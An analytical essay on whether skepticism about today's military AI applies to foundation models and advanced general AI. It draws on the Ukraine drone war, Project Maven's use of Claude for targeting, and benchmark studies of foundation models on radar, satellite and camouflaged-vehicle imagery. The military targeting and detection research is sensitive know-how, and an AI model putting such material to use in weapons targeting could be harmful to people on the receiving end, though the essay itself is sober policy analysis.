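# Does Skepticism About Today's Military AI Apply to Advanced General AI?

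## What do skeptics of military AI claim, and what do their claims rest on?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or reasoning, such as identifying vehicles in drone footage, predicting when an aircraft will need repair or proposing targets. Many people who run or equip those forces expect it to change war itself. The Pentagon's AI strategy predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, has compared its effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons. Steckler (2026) reports both claims in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, but most of the paper explains why such a large change may not happen soon.

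Many strategists, engineers and officers are skeptical of military AI, but few of them think it useless. They disagree with its proponents about how much it will change war, and how soon. King (2023), in *AI At War*, thinks drone swarms are unlikely to replace troops and computers are unlikely to replace commanders, but he also thinks data and AI may be the most important intelligence tool that armed forces now have.

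### Five kinds of AI

The debate over military AI also covers several different types of system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which uses the military as its case study, argues that most critiques target "AI" in general, although each type of system has its own limits.

A narrow machine learning model has learned one task from data. A well-known military example is the early form of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with drone video. According to King, the first version could detect 38 classes of object by that July, and by the end of the year special operators fighting the Islamic State group were using it to find and track people and vehicles. Narrow systems like this, which detect, classify, track or nominate targets from sensor data, can be called perception-and-targeting AI.

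A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that users can apply to many tasks with little or no further training. The most capable text-based foundation models at a given time are called frontier language models, and Maven now includes one, Anthropic's Claude. Steckler cites an official of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures come from one official and measure only targets processed. Steckler notes that the bombing of Iran, which Maven sped up, has struggled to produce favorable strategic results.

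An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), a paper on command and control from an American policy group, adds that an agent does this "without constant human intervention". *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) gives the military example of software that would conduct cyberattacks on its own.

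Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its contributors had in mind a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. The military examples are hypothetical. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an AGI that simulates a battle accurately enough to find the route through prepared enemy defenses with the fewest losses.

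Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a scenario in which a state automates AI research before its rivals and pulls so far ahead that it can develop new "wonder weapons". It would then hold a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival without unacceptable losses.

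### What counts as a revolution in military affairs

Many strategists judge whether AI will transform war using the idea of a revolution in military affairs, which is Soviet in origin. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists believed that the United States was undermining Soviet plans against NATO by linking sensors that find targets to precision weapons that hit them. Those plans relied on superior numbers and successive waves of attacking forces. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, asked Andrew Krepinevich, an officer on his staff, whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich's answer, which circulated in July 1992, was broadly yes.

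That assessment, which Krepinevich published as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), contains the test that later writers apply to AI. A revolution occurs when four things combine and fundamentally alter how armed forces fight:

- technological change
- the evolution of military systems, as forces build the technology into their equipment
- operational innovation, meaning new ways of fighting
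- organizational adaptation, meaning new kinds of unit and command suited to fighting that way

The name later changed from "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs", largely because some readers equated the revolution with its technology.

Two years after the assessment, Krepinevich set out the history in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), an article for The National Interest. He argues that each of the four elements is necessary and none is sufficient, and that the gain in military effectiveness is often tenfold or more. His clearest case is the Western Front in 1940. British and French armored forces roughly equaled the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios, but Germany had worked out how to use them together and had built the organization to do it. New technology can also take a long time to matter this much. Cannon appeared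 on European battlefields in significant numbers in about the 1320s, but siege guns didn't start forcing large numbers of cities to surrender until almost a century later.

In *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (2022), Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four-part test to AI in the United States and China. He found that the technology was advancing quickly but unevenly. AI could do impressive things with language and images, but it could fail outside its training environment, and an enemy could manipulate it. Military systems had many applications for AI but little depth. Prominent programs such as the Loyal Wingman drone were still young, and the armed forces often had trouble obtaining good training data. Operations had hardly changed. American concepts still centered on long-range fires, maneuver and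 information dominance, which AI might assist without transforming. China's main concept of warfare seemed similarly unchanged, although some Chinese strategists were writing about a more radical "intelligentized" kind of war. Neither country had changed how it organized its forces because of AI.

He concluded that AI "appears unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs in the near term". In a longer work, *The "AI RMA"*, he judged AI more likely to complete the revolution that precision weapons had begun than to start a new one.

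Daniels limited the claim to the near term and named developments that would weaken it, including learning methods that need less computing power, models that soldiers could understand well enough to trust, dependable testing at scale, and new doctrine that incorporates AI. He published in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his evidence predates the use of language models for targeting that Steckler describes. The four parts of the test also depend on one another. Daniels attributes the absence of new operations and organizations partly to immature technology, so better technology could eventually change his answers on those points too.

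Others get different results from the same test. A writer for Global Security Review applies it to the Maven system and is more hopeful, counting the Pentagon AI offices that followed Maven as organizational change, but still thinks a true revolution requires a shift in military culture. The test is hard to apply to China because, as Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, nobody can accurately measure how far the Chinese military has integrated AI into its forces. The historical cases are also open to dispute. Daniels treats American carrier aviation as a decisive advantage over Japan, while Krepinevich's 1992 assessment found that neither navy gained the kind of dominance that Germany had on land.

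In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) accepts that AI has revolutionary potential but wants the armed forces to wait for proof before they reorganize around it. He cites two earlier cases in which the US military planned around a technology too soon. In the 1950s, the Army replaced its regiments with five "atomic-ready" battle groups per division because it expected tactical nuclear weapons to define the next war. Those weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat. In the 2000s, the Future Combat Systems program planned around automated and unmanned formations that the technology could not yet deliver, and it cost tens of billions of dollars before its cancellation.

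### Five families of argument

The reasons skeptics give for doubting a revolution sort fairly well into five families, though most authors use more than one.

The first claim is that the machines are brittle and data-hungry. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those in training. King makes one of the strongest versions of this claim, writing that even the tiniest change in the environment or the data renders machine learning useless. In Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, Tom Stefanick argues that algorithms need huge amounts of accurately labeled and relevant examples, and that enemies work hardest to hide or falsify the examples a military most wants, such as signals from their sensors.

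Other skeptics accept that machines predict well but argue that prediction is not enough. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that as machines make prediction easier, good data and judgment become more valuable. They define judgment as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Good data and judgment may be scarcer in war than in commerce, so relying more on AI would make people more important.

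Some skeptics point to how slowly armed forces adopt new technology. Steckler lists eight barriers to AI in the US military, including culture, procurement, industry and oversight. As an example of slow change, he cites the Army's fitness test, which the Army began working to replace in 2013 and settled on a replacement for in June 2025. He builds on the work of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who argues that the spread of a military technology depends on money and on how much an organization must change to use it. He also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a state's ability to spread a technology matters more than having invented it. Steckler wants the Pentagon to move faster, so his skepticism is about the speed of adoption. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise calls the American gap in military AI institutional rather than technological.

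Some skeptics, such as Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, base their claims on how enemies behave and on the nature of war. Opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfectly intelligent system would sometimes lose. They also counter whatever works, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. War is also physical, so an army that takes the best route through a prepared defense still loses lives and equipment. And because war is political, military strength isn't always enough. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not because it lacked military strength.

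The last argument rests on nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. On this view, nuclear weapons limit what any military advantage can achieve against a state that has them.

### Which of these could expire?

These arguments rest on different kinds of fact. The objection that AI is brittle and needs a lot of data depends on how particular systems work, and that changes. If a later system copes with unfamiliar conditions and learns from few examples, the objection no longer applies to that system, even if it was sound for earlier ones. King argues from how AI currently works to its possible effects "in any conceivable future", which follows only if future systems share the faults of present ones.

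There is some reason to expect narrow systems to remain brittle. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes their brittleness to their inability to adapt by themselves: when the inputs shift, people have to step in, and making the system larger does not change this. Whether the same is true of foundation models and agents is an open question, but skeptics have already extended the criticism to both. Plummer lists the confident fabrications of language models alongside failures of computer vision, such as an autonomous system's failure to detect Marines approaching inside a cardboard box. Opponents of military cyber agents can similarly argue that such software would stall or misfire when it met an unexpected state or a deceptive input.

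The arguments about slow adoption, adaptive enemies and nuclear weapons are mostly about the world rather than the technology, and a better model would not by itself fix slow procurement or remove an enemy's warheads. Weisiger and Fearon both argue on the assumption that AGI arrives. Steckler makes a similar distinction, writing that many of the technical limits on autonomous drones "may evaporate" with sustained research, while other bottlenecks are far less open to technical solutions. The two kinds of limit overlap, however. Enemies partly cause the shortage of data that Stefanick describes, and some of the slowness in adoption is a reasonable response to unreliable machines, so it could ease as they improve.

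Skeptics mean different things by judgment. King leans toward treating it as a skill, the ability to weigh mixed political and military information under uncertainty, when he doubts that an algorithm could make command decisions. Machines might acquire that skill, and the argument from judgment could then stop applying, along with the one about brittleness. Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition is closer to deciding whose purposes a war serves, which may remain up to people however capable machines become.

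How long the record of failures in narrow systems remains a useful guide also depends on how AI improves. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less, bringing an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* questions whether AGI is a single threshold followed by a sudden jump, since capabilities may keep growing without one. The record could become outdated almost at once if Zweibelson is right, but under steady growth it would do so one task at a time, and armed forces could watch it happen.

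## When people argue about military AI, which kind of AI do they mean?

People who argue about military AI often mean several kinds at once. A writer may begin with a drone that steers itself into a truck, move on to the growth of language models, and end with a conclusion about "AI". The writer is then using evidence about one kind of system to support claims about another, which makes it hard to tell what would prove the writer wrong.

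### What the label covers

*Stop Saying "AI"*, the February 2026 paper that objects to this habit, sorts military systems into four groups by the work they do.

| Group | Examples | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Clearview AI's facial recognition; Israel's Lavender, which scores people as possible targets | False matches; bias; commanders who leave the choice of whom to kill to the software |
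| Autonomous weapons | Guidance for a drone's last stretch of flight; uncrewed wingmen for fighter pilots; swarms | Mistaken targeting; too many aircraft for one person to supervise; swarm behavior that nobody can interpret |
| Support for operations | Software that predicts when aircraft need repair; automated refueling; wargames | Gaps in the data, because aircraft that crash often leave none; strategies that nobody can explain |
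| Office work | GAMECHANGER, which searches Pentagon policy documents; chatbots for email and reports | Invented facts; altered legal terms; training data that an enemy has poisoned |

In two of the paper's cases, the concern about one system doesn't apply to the other. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its recognition software on more than 800,000 frames. At ordinary film or computer speeds, that is less than ten hours of footage, so it is reasonable to ask, as the paper does, whether that is enough for a weapon. A chatbot that summarizes regulations may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that means something else in law.

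These groups describe tasks, though, and the same technology appears in several of them. Image recognition helps intelligence analysts and also guides weapons, while language models are used in intelligence, wargaming and office work. Better language models could therefore quickly change how a headquarters works without changing a missile's seeker. Whether an old criticism still applies depends on the model as well as the task.

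### From drones to AI in general

Skeptics draw much of their evidence from the war in Ukraine. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre described what he had seen there earlier that year. Both sides used drones heavily, but people flew most of them by remote control, so jamming the radio link made them useless. Ukrainian developers were working on software to fly the last stretch to the target. At a demonstration, a pilot locked onto a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into it. Scharre called this "very simple technology", with no sophisticated machine learning. The software locked onto some pixels and kept them in the center of the picture.

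*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds the country built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that the 10,000 includes only drones that definitely used AI guidance, so the true share may have been higher.

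According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units now use a drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 meters. Its neural network, trained on hours of combat footage, recognizes vehicles and aircraft, which is a step beyond the pixel lock that Scharre saw. A person still selects the target. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI target recognition as a regular feature of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, although the experts it cites expect to need operators for years.

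Two other figures from 2026 are easy to misread as measures of autonomy. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in September that drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes. That figure includes drones flown by human pilots. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fiber-optic drones have grown from about a fifth to 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses. These drones trail a cable, which leaves no signal to jam, so they avoid jamming without using AI.

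This record supports a narrow conclusion about drone guidance, but writers and readers tend to draw wider ones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armored vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Such failures help explain why both sides turned to fiber-optic drones. The subtitle appropriately limits the study to Russian and Ukrainian drone programs, but the phrase "battlefield AI revolution" is much broader and encourages readers to treat the Lancet's failure as evidence against intelligence software, planning tools and anything else called AI.

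*Stop Saying "AI"* makes the same mistake. It opens its discussion of target recommendation by noting "how brittle AI systems can be", citing a 2019 article on how easily people can fool deep learning. It then turns to Lavender, which ranks people using phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address. Lavender may well be brittle, but the paper offers no evidence that it fails in the way the article describes.

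King's claim about "any conceivable future" takes the inference furthest, and the drones in Ukraine would be weak evidence for it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because the software has to run on cheap chips inside an expendable aircraft. Those models are limited partly to keep costs down, so their limits reveal little about what a much larger model could do.

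### From language models to the battlefield

The same gap between small and large models can also mislead optimists. After describing the pixel lock, Scharre says that the battlefield is "still several years behind the state-of-the-art in AI". He then says that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every six months, and that by 2030 developers could be training models with a million times more effective computing power. A listener could easily conclude that drones will improve at a similar pace once armed forces catch up.

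But the gap is more than a delay, because a frontier language model runs in a data center. The drone would need a radio link to reach it, and jamming cuts that link. Better language models might improve the drone indirectly, for instance by helping engineers write its software, but that argument needs more steps and Scharre doesn't make it. He also says nobody knows what the models of 2030 will be able to do.

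Scharre's last example is a third kind of AI. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software from a small company called Heron Systems beat an experienced Air Force pilot 15 to 0 in simulated dogfights. Heron had set 100 AI agents to fly against one another in simulation until the winner had more than 30 years of flight time. This method suits tasks that a computer can simulate well, and it has little to do with language models. Scharre seems aware that skills don't transfer freely between systems, because he says China's data on faces won't help it train AI fighter pilots, and the same caution applies to text data.

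Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, connect the kinds of AI more directly by dividing recent history into three waves: predictive AI, which includes image recognition, then generative AI such as chatbots, and now AI agents. They project "agentic warfare", in which agents do more of the intelligence, planning, logistics and decision-making. They also note that many uses of agents are still experimental, that agents have so far proved rather limited, and that the three waves are only one way to frame the history.

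Even so, the sequence suggests that each wave replaces the last, which is misleading for weapons. The Lupynis belongs to the first wave but went into service during the third. Some of the evidence for the promise of agents is also commercial, such as a two-person telehealth company that uses more than a dozen AI tools and reportedly expects $1.8 billion in sales this year. Rickli and Knappe reason that if a lone founder can use AI to expand a business, others could misuse the same potential. That is plausible for work that people do on computers, and most of the functions they list are staff work of that kind. Agents could therefore transform a headquarters well before they change much at the front.

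Headlines add to the confusion. The Insider's *General AI* (2026), whose title is perhaps a pun on the military rank, is about data platforms and drones in Ukraine. NPR reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. In the same story, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind the Lupynis, calls his software "very different" from the AI that powers Claude. He thinks drones that decide on their own targets are imaginable, but "some years in the future". Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in reassuring people, but unlike Zelenskyy, he says which system he means.

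### Project Maven, before and after language models

Project Maven shows why the distinction is getting harder to draw. The 2017 version was clearly narrow machine learning. Its models labeled objects in drone video, and people decided what a labeled truck meant and whether to act on it. Criticisms of Maven at that stage were about image recognition, so anyone could test those criticisms by comparing the labels with the footage.

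Steckler's official credits the later fivefold gain in targets processed to Claude, a different kind of model, one that works with language. The official's figures don't show which steps Claude took over.

MetaConstellation, a comparable platform from the American data company Palantir, gives a better idea of how the parts fit together. *Stop Saying "AI"* describes it largely from the company's own claims. The platform gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media. Computer-vision models then detect and track vehicles and buildings, while language-processing models search text for the location and intentions of hostile groups. Users write simple rules that trigger alerts, and officers can ask the system questions in plain English.

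An error at any of these points can look the same at the end. Suppose a vision model labels a bus as a troop carrier. A language model may then describe the troop carrier in a clear, confident paragraph, and the officer who reads it may never see the picture. A better language model would improve the paragraph but might not fix the label. The label could also be right and the paragraph wrong, a fault the 2017 version of Maven could not have had.

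"Maven is brittle" and "Maven has improved enormously" can both be true because they can refer to different parts of the system. Old evidence about Maven's image recognition still applies as long as Maven uses the old kind of image recognition. If one large model that handles both images and text took over the labeling, that evidence would no longer apply, even though the program would still be called Maven. *Stop Saying "AI"* acknowledges in a footnote that a language model inside another system complicates matters. Vendors have little reason to clarify which models their products use. The Insider reports that Palantir describes another of its products, Gotham, as an "AI-powered kill chain", a phrase that could cover almost any mixture of models.

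### The case for a broad definition

Some writers deliberately group different kinds of AI together. Kreps and colleagues did not ask contributors to their edited volume to use a particular definition of AGI, and James Fearon chose a very wide one for his chapter. He notes that others distinguish today's machine learning and language models from human-level AI, and both of these from superintelligence. He uses "AGI" for all of them because people have based claims of a military revolution on each, and he wants his argument to answer every version.

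The wide definition works well for Fearon's main argument, which is about what AI could not do to a state with nuclear weapons. If superintelligence could not remove the danger of retaliation, then no weaker system could, and critics can't object that they had a more powerful system in mind. The wide definition also spares Fearon from describing superintelligence, since he regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as "more of a placeholder than a definition".

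It works less well for his other main claim, that AGI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people and help small groups undermine trust in government. Whether that claim holds depends on what the system can do. Fearon observes that mass subversion is already happening and doesn't need much help from AI. Building a pathogen may need a great deal of help, and calling every system "AGI" hides this difference.

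His first footnote has a similar problem. He quotes Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security as an example of the claim that AI will rival the nuclear revolution, then cites writers on AGI and superintelligence. But Drexel expects a revolution from "AI's integration across the full spectrum of military operations". He is describing how widely armed forces adopt AI, and slow procurement would be a more direct objection to that than nuclear deterrence.

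### Three questions for any claim

A claim about military AI is much easier to judge once it answers three questions:

1. Which system is it about?
2. Which task does that system do?
3. By which steps does success at the task lead to a military effect?

CSIS's account of drone guidance clearly identifies the kind of AI it means: a small onboard module that flies a drone to a target a person has already chosen. Because the module doesn't need a radio link or a skilled pilot for the final approach, the share of drones that hit their targets rises from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from between five and ten to fewer than two, which fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. Strikes become cheaper, and soldiers can learn to use the system in a day or less.

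The evidence for some of these steps is thin. CSIS relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reason to favor their own products. It says that strikes became "three to four times" more likely to succeed, which fits a starting success rate of 20% but not 10%. The figures also don't show how cheaper strikes affect who holds ground. Fiber-optic drones defeat jamming too, so only gains beyond what a cable provides should be attributed to AI.

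The evidence on Maven is weaker for the third question, because the number of targets processed doesn't show what military result followed. No AGI exists yet, so a forecast about it has to assume an answer to the first question, and the forecaster should state what abilities the system is supposed to have. The third question can still be studied today, because many of the steps toward a military result depend on factories, commanders, enemies and governments that already exist.

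## Are foundation models still brittle and data-hungry?

Skeptics called AI brittle and data-hungry after watching narrow systems fail. Foundation models differ from those systems in ways relevant to both criticisms, and since 2025 researchers have tested many of them on radar, satellite and battlefield images. The results weaken the criticism about data more than the one about brittleness. Some models can now learn to recognize a vehicle from a few dozen pictures, but their accuracy can still fall by half when the viewing angle changes.

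### Why a classifier fails somewhere new

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, describes how developers build one. They start with examples whose correct labels they know. A formula called a loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to shrink that distance. Training therefore looks for the function h that gives the smallest average loss over n examples:

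average loss = (1/n) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss function. The formula covers only images in the training set. A low loss carries over to new images only if they resemble the training images, with the same kind of sensor, similar distances and angles, and a similar mix of objects. If they differ in such ways, engineers call it distribution shift.

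Training favors any feature that helps the model tell the labels apart, even one unrelated to the object. Suppose every picture of a missile launcher shows it in a desert and every picture of a fuel truck shows it on a road. Sand then predicts "launcher" perfectly, and the model may come to depend on it. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, call such features visual shortcuts. Developers usually test the model on images held back from the same collection, where the launchers also stand on sand, so the test doesn't reveal the shortcut. If an enemy then parks a launcher in a forest, the model may label it a truck.

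The model may also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each label on their list and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If "launcher", "truck" and "tank" score 5, 2 and 1, the usual conversion gives "launcher" about 94%. That figure only compares the labels with one another and doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set, so a picture of a barn could also be labeled a launcher at 94%.

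War makes both problems worse. A company that builds driverless cars can easily photograph streetlights, but few people can photograph an enemy's newest missile from every side. Stefanick, writing for Brookings, contrasts armed forces with internet platforms, whose users supply captioned pictures for free and mostly have no reason to corrupt them. Armed forces have to build special sensors and pay people to collect and label the data. Their sensors also differ from one aircraft to the next, and snow, smoke and mud change what the sensors record. An enemy can also change what they record on purpose, by looking for paint, netting or decoys that make the model fail.

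### The Air Force's missile detector

In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a failure of this kind. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recognition program performed well under ideal conditions. The Air Force first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that on the second sensor's data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

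He worried more about the program's confidence, which was about 90%. He described it as "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had chosen the training data. The headline called the 90% a "success rate", but it was the software's own estimate of how often it was right, not a measured rate.

The article draws on the work of Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, to explain the failure. She says an algorithm becomes brittle, unable to "generalize or adapt", when its training data has too many images of one kind, taken from one vantage point, and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Armed forces are prone to this because they collect whatever data is useful at the time, so they may have huge archives of overhead drone video and almost none shot from the side.

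The case fits her diagnosis, but it is an anecdote about one experimental program. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from Simpson's account which change caused the failure. He also didn't say how many images there were. He didn't conclude that the Air Force should stop using AI to find targets.

### What has changed since then

Four techniques have reduced what a developer needs to build a detector, and each addresses a different part of the old complaint that AI is brittle and data-hungry.

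Broad pretraining mainly reduces the need for labeled data. Developers can now train an image model on billions of unlabeled pictures, for example by teaching it to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph. The trained model converts any image into a list of numbers, and similar objects get similar numbers. A developer can then train a small classifier on these numbers for a particular task, using far fewer labeled examples. Pretraining should also reduce brittleness, because billions of pictures cover more conditions than one military collection does. But it can only help with a sensor whose images look something like the pretraining data.

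A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can do a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt (few-shot learning) or from a description alone (zero-shot learning). An analyst could show it three pictures of a new launcher and ask for others like it, without retraining the model. This answers the complaint that each new target requires thousands of examples and a long wait for a new model.

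Open-vocabulary detection removes the fixed list of targets that limited early Maven. A detector such as GroundingDINO looks for whatever a written phrase describes. It is better at finding a vehicle than at identifying exactly which one it is, so Stein and colleagues used it to draw boxes around vehicles in computer-edited pictures, corrected the boxes by hand, and took each vehicle's name from the original photograph.

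Synthetic data addresses the shortage of pictures of rare equipment. Developers can generate new training images or edit old ones to show conditions that no one photographed. Stein and colleagues cite an earlier military study that improved detection with an image generator adapted on as few as eight real photographs per vehicle. The method depends on realistic images, which are hardest to generate for the equipment that an enemy hides best.

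### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Its images are a hard test for pretraining because the web contains very few of them, and a tank on radar looks very different from a tank in a photograph.

Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, ran this test at the Air Force Research Laboratory with 16 pretrained models and ten recognition tasks. He first used the models without further training, giving each test image the label of the closest training image. The web-trained models did badly. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 34%, while a radar-trained model with 11 million averaged 60%. Pretraining on ordinary satellite photographs didn't help. One model trained that way averaged 26%, against 31% for a version of the same size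 trained on web pictures.

He then adapted several models to each task with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. After that, the general model nearly caught up, averaging 71.7% across the ten tasks against 73.5% for a version he had also tuned on about 110,000 public radar images.

The most useful result doesn't show up in the averages. Six of the tasks use a dataset of 40 types of ground vehicle, including cars, buses, trucks and tractors. In one of these tasks, the training and test images come from the same conditions, and in the other five, a single condition differs between them. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that three of the adapted models identified correctly.

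| What changed between training and test | General model | Also tuned on public radar images | Also tuned on unlabeled images from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| Polarization of the radio waves | 87.7 | 84.5 | 95.5 |
| Height of the viewing angle | 45.6 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Side from which the radar views the vehicle | 34.8 | 36.6 | 66.0 |
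| Background, from simple to cluttered | 23.0 | 27.1 | 47.6 |

King's claim that the tiniest change renders machine learning useless is wrong for these models. Switching from one radar band to another lowered their accuracy by roughly two to four points. Changing the angle did much more damage. Two of the three models lost more than half their accuracy when they were trained on images taken from 15 degrees above the horizon and tested on images from 30, 45 and 60 degrees. This test is close to a controlled version of the Air Force failure.

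The model in the last column did much better because Inkawhich had added 68,000 radar images from the same dataset, without their labels, to its pretraining. Those images probably showed the same vehicles under some of the test conditions, so the gain may come more from having seen similar images than from an ability to generalize. Inkawhich drew a similar lesson, writing that "data is gold, even if it's unlabeled".

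His tests with few labels support the same conclusion. With ten labeled images per vehicle, the model tuned on public radar images beat the general one by about seven points. With 100 or more, the general model was slightly ahead. The model given unlabeled images from the same dataset beat both by more than 20 points with up to 100 labeled images per vehicle. Models can now learn well from a few labels, provided someone has already collected a large set of relevant radar images.

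Other researchers report the same obstacle. *SARVLM* (2025) found that models pretrained on ordinary or satellite photographs did poorly at matching radar images with written descriptions. But a general model reached 82% on a recognition test after the researchers trained one small added layer on labeled radar images, compared with 87% for their radar-trained model. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for 116 radar-related models. Vision-language models built specifically for radar did not clearly beat those trained on a mixture of satellite images, which the review attributes to the scarcity of large, public, labeled radar collections.

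These comparisons rely on public data. Armed forces hold unpublished radar archives, and a model tuned on a good one might do considerably better than anything in the table. Chen and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology and Inkawhich at an American military laboratory, so they may know more than they can publish.

### Satellite photographs

Ordinary satellite photographs should suit foundation models better because they look more like pictures on the web. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 images of military sites such as airports, ports, barracks, launch sites and radar stations. The models had no training examples from the collection. Most questions had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

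Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had the best average at 71%. One of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4o followed, both just under 70%. The average across all 43 models was 52%. When Gemini had to name the specific type of site, it was right 88% of the time without being given any examples, which early Maven's developers could not have expected from their models. The models were weaker on the details an analyst needs. The best score was about 64% for counting objects and 67% for saying what a facility was for.

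The models did worst at locating objects. Each had to draw a box around an object described in a phrase, such as a particular pier beside a warship. GPT-5.4 succeeded about half the time, the next-best model succeeded a quarter of the time, and many models never did.

Gemini scored zero at locating objects while leading on many other tasks, which suggests that some models failed because they wrote the coordinates in the wrong format. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in the same test because it had written the descriptions of the objects and drafted many of the answers, which people then corrected. The study included no detector trained on these targets, so it can't show whether a narrow system would have beaten the general ones. It also tested models available by the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

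The robustness test was also mild. Lai and colleagues added random noise to some images and blanked out random parts of others, and the best models still answered about 80% of the questions correctly. An enemy trying to hide a launcher would deliberately choose which part of the picture to obscure.

### Camouflage and deception

Stein and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organization TNO, tested how well a detector recognizes deliberately concealed vehicles. They fine-tuned a broadly pretrained GroundingDINO detector on 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 types of military vehicle, then tested it on 303 web photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines whether the detector names the vehicle correctly and how closely its box fits the vehicle.

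Without camouflage, the detector scored 86.6 using only 24 pictures per vehicle, which supports the view that pretraining has reduced how much data models need. With camouflage, the score fell to 56.8. Foliage and netting lowered it most because they break up the vehicle's outline, which the detector's broad pretraining had not prepared it for.

The researchers then used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs. When these edited images made up a quarter of the training set, the score rose to 69.9, recovering a little less than half of the loss. The detector's score on vehicles without camouflage barely changed. Covering parts of the training photographs with plain black bars also raised the score, to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

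The method worked less well for multi-spectral camouflage, a material meant to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor. The editing model's training data probably included few examples of it. The model imitated the material badly, and detection of those vehicles got slightly worse. The researchers then tuned the editing model with 14 pairs of pictures showing a vehicle with and without the material. The detection score for those vehicles rose from 70.9 to 76.5, and to 79.8 with more edited images. But adding those extra images cut the score across all types of camouflage to 64.9.

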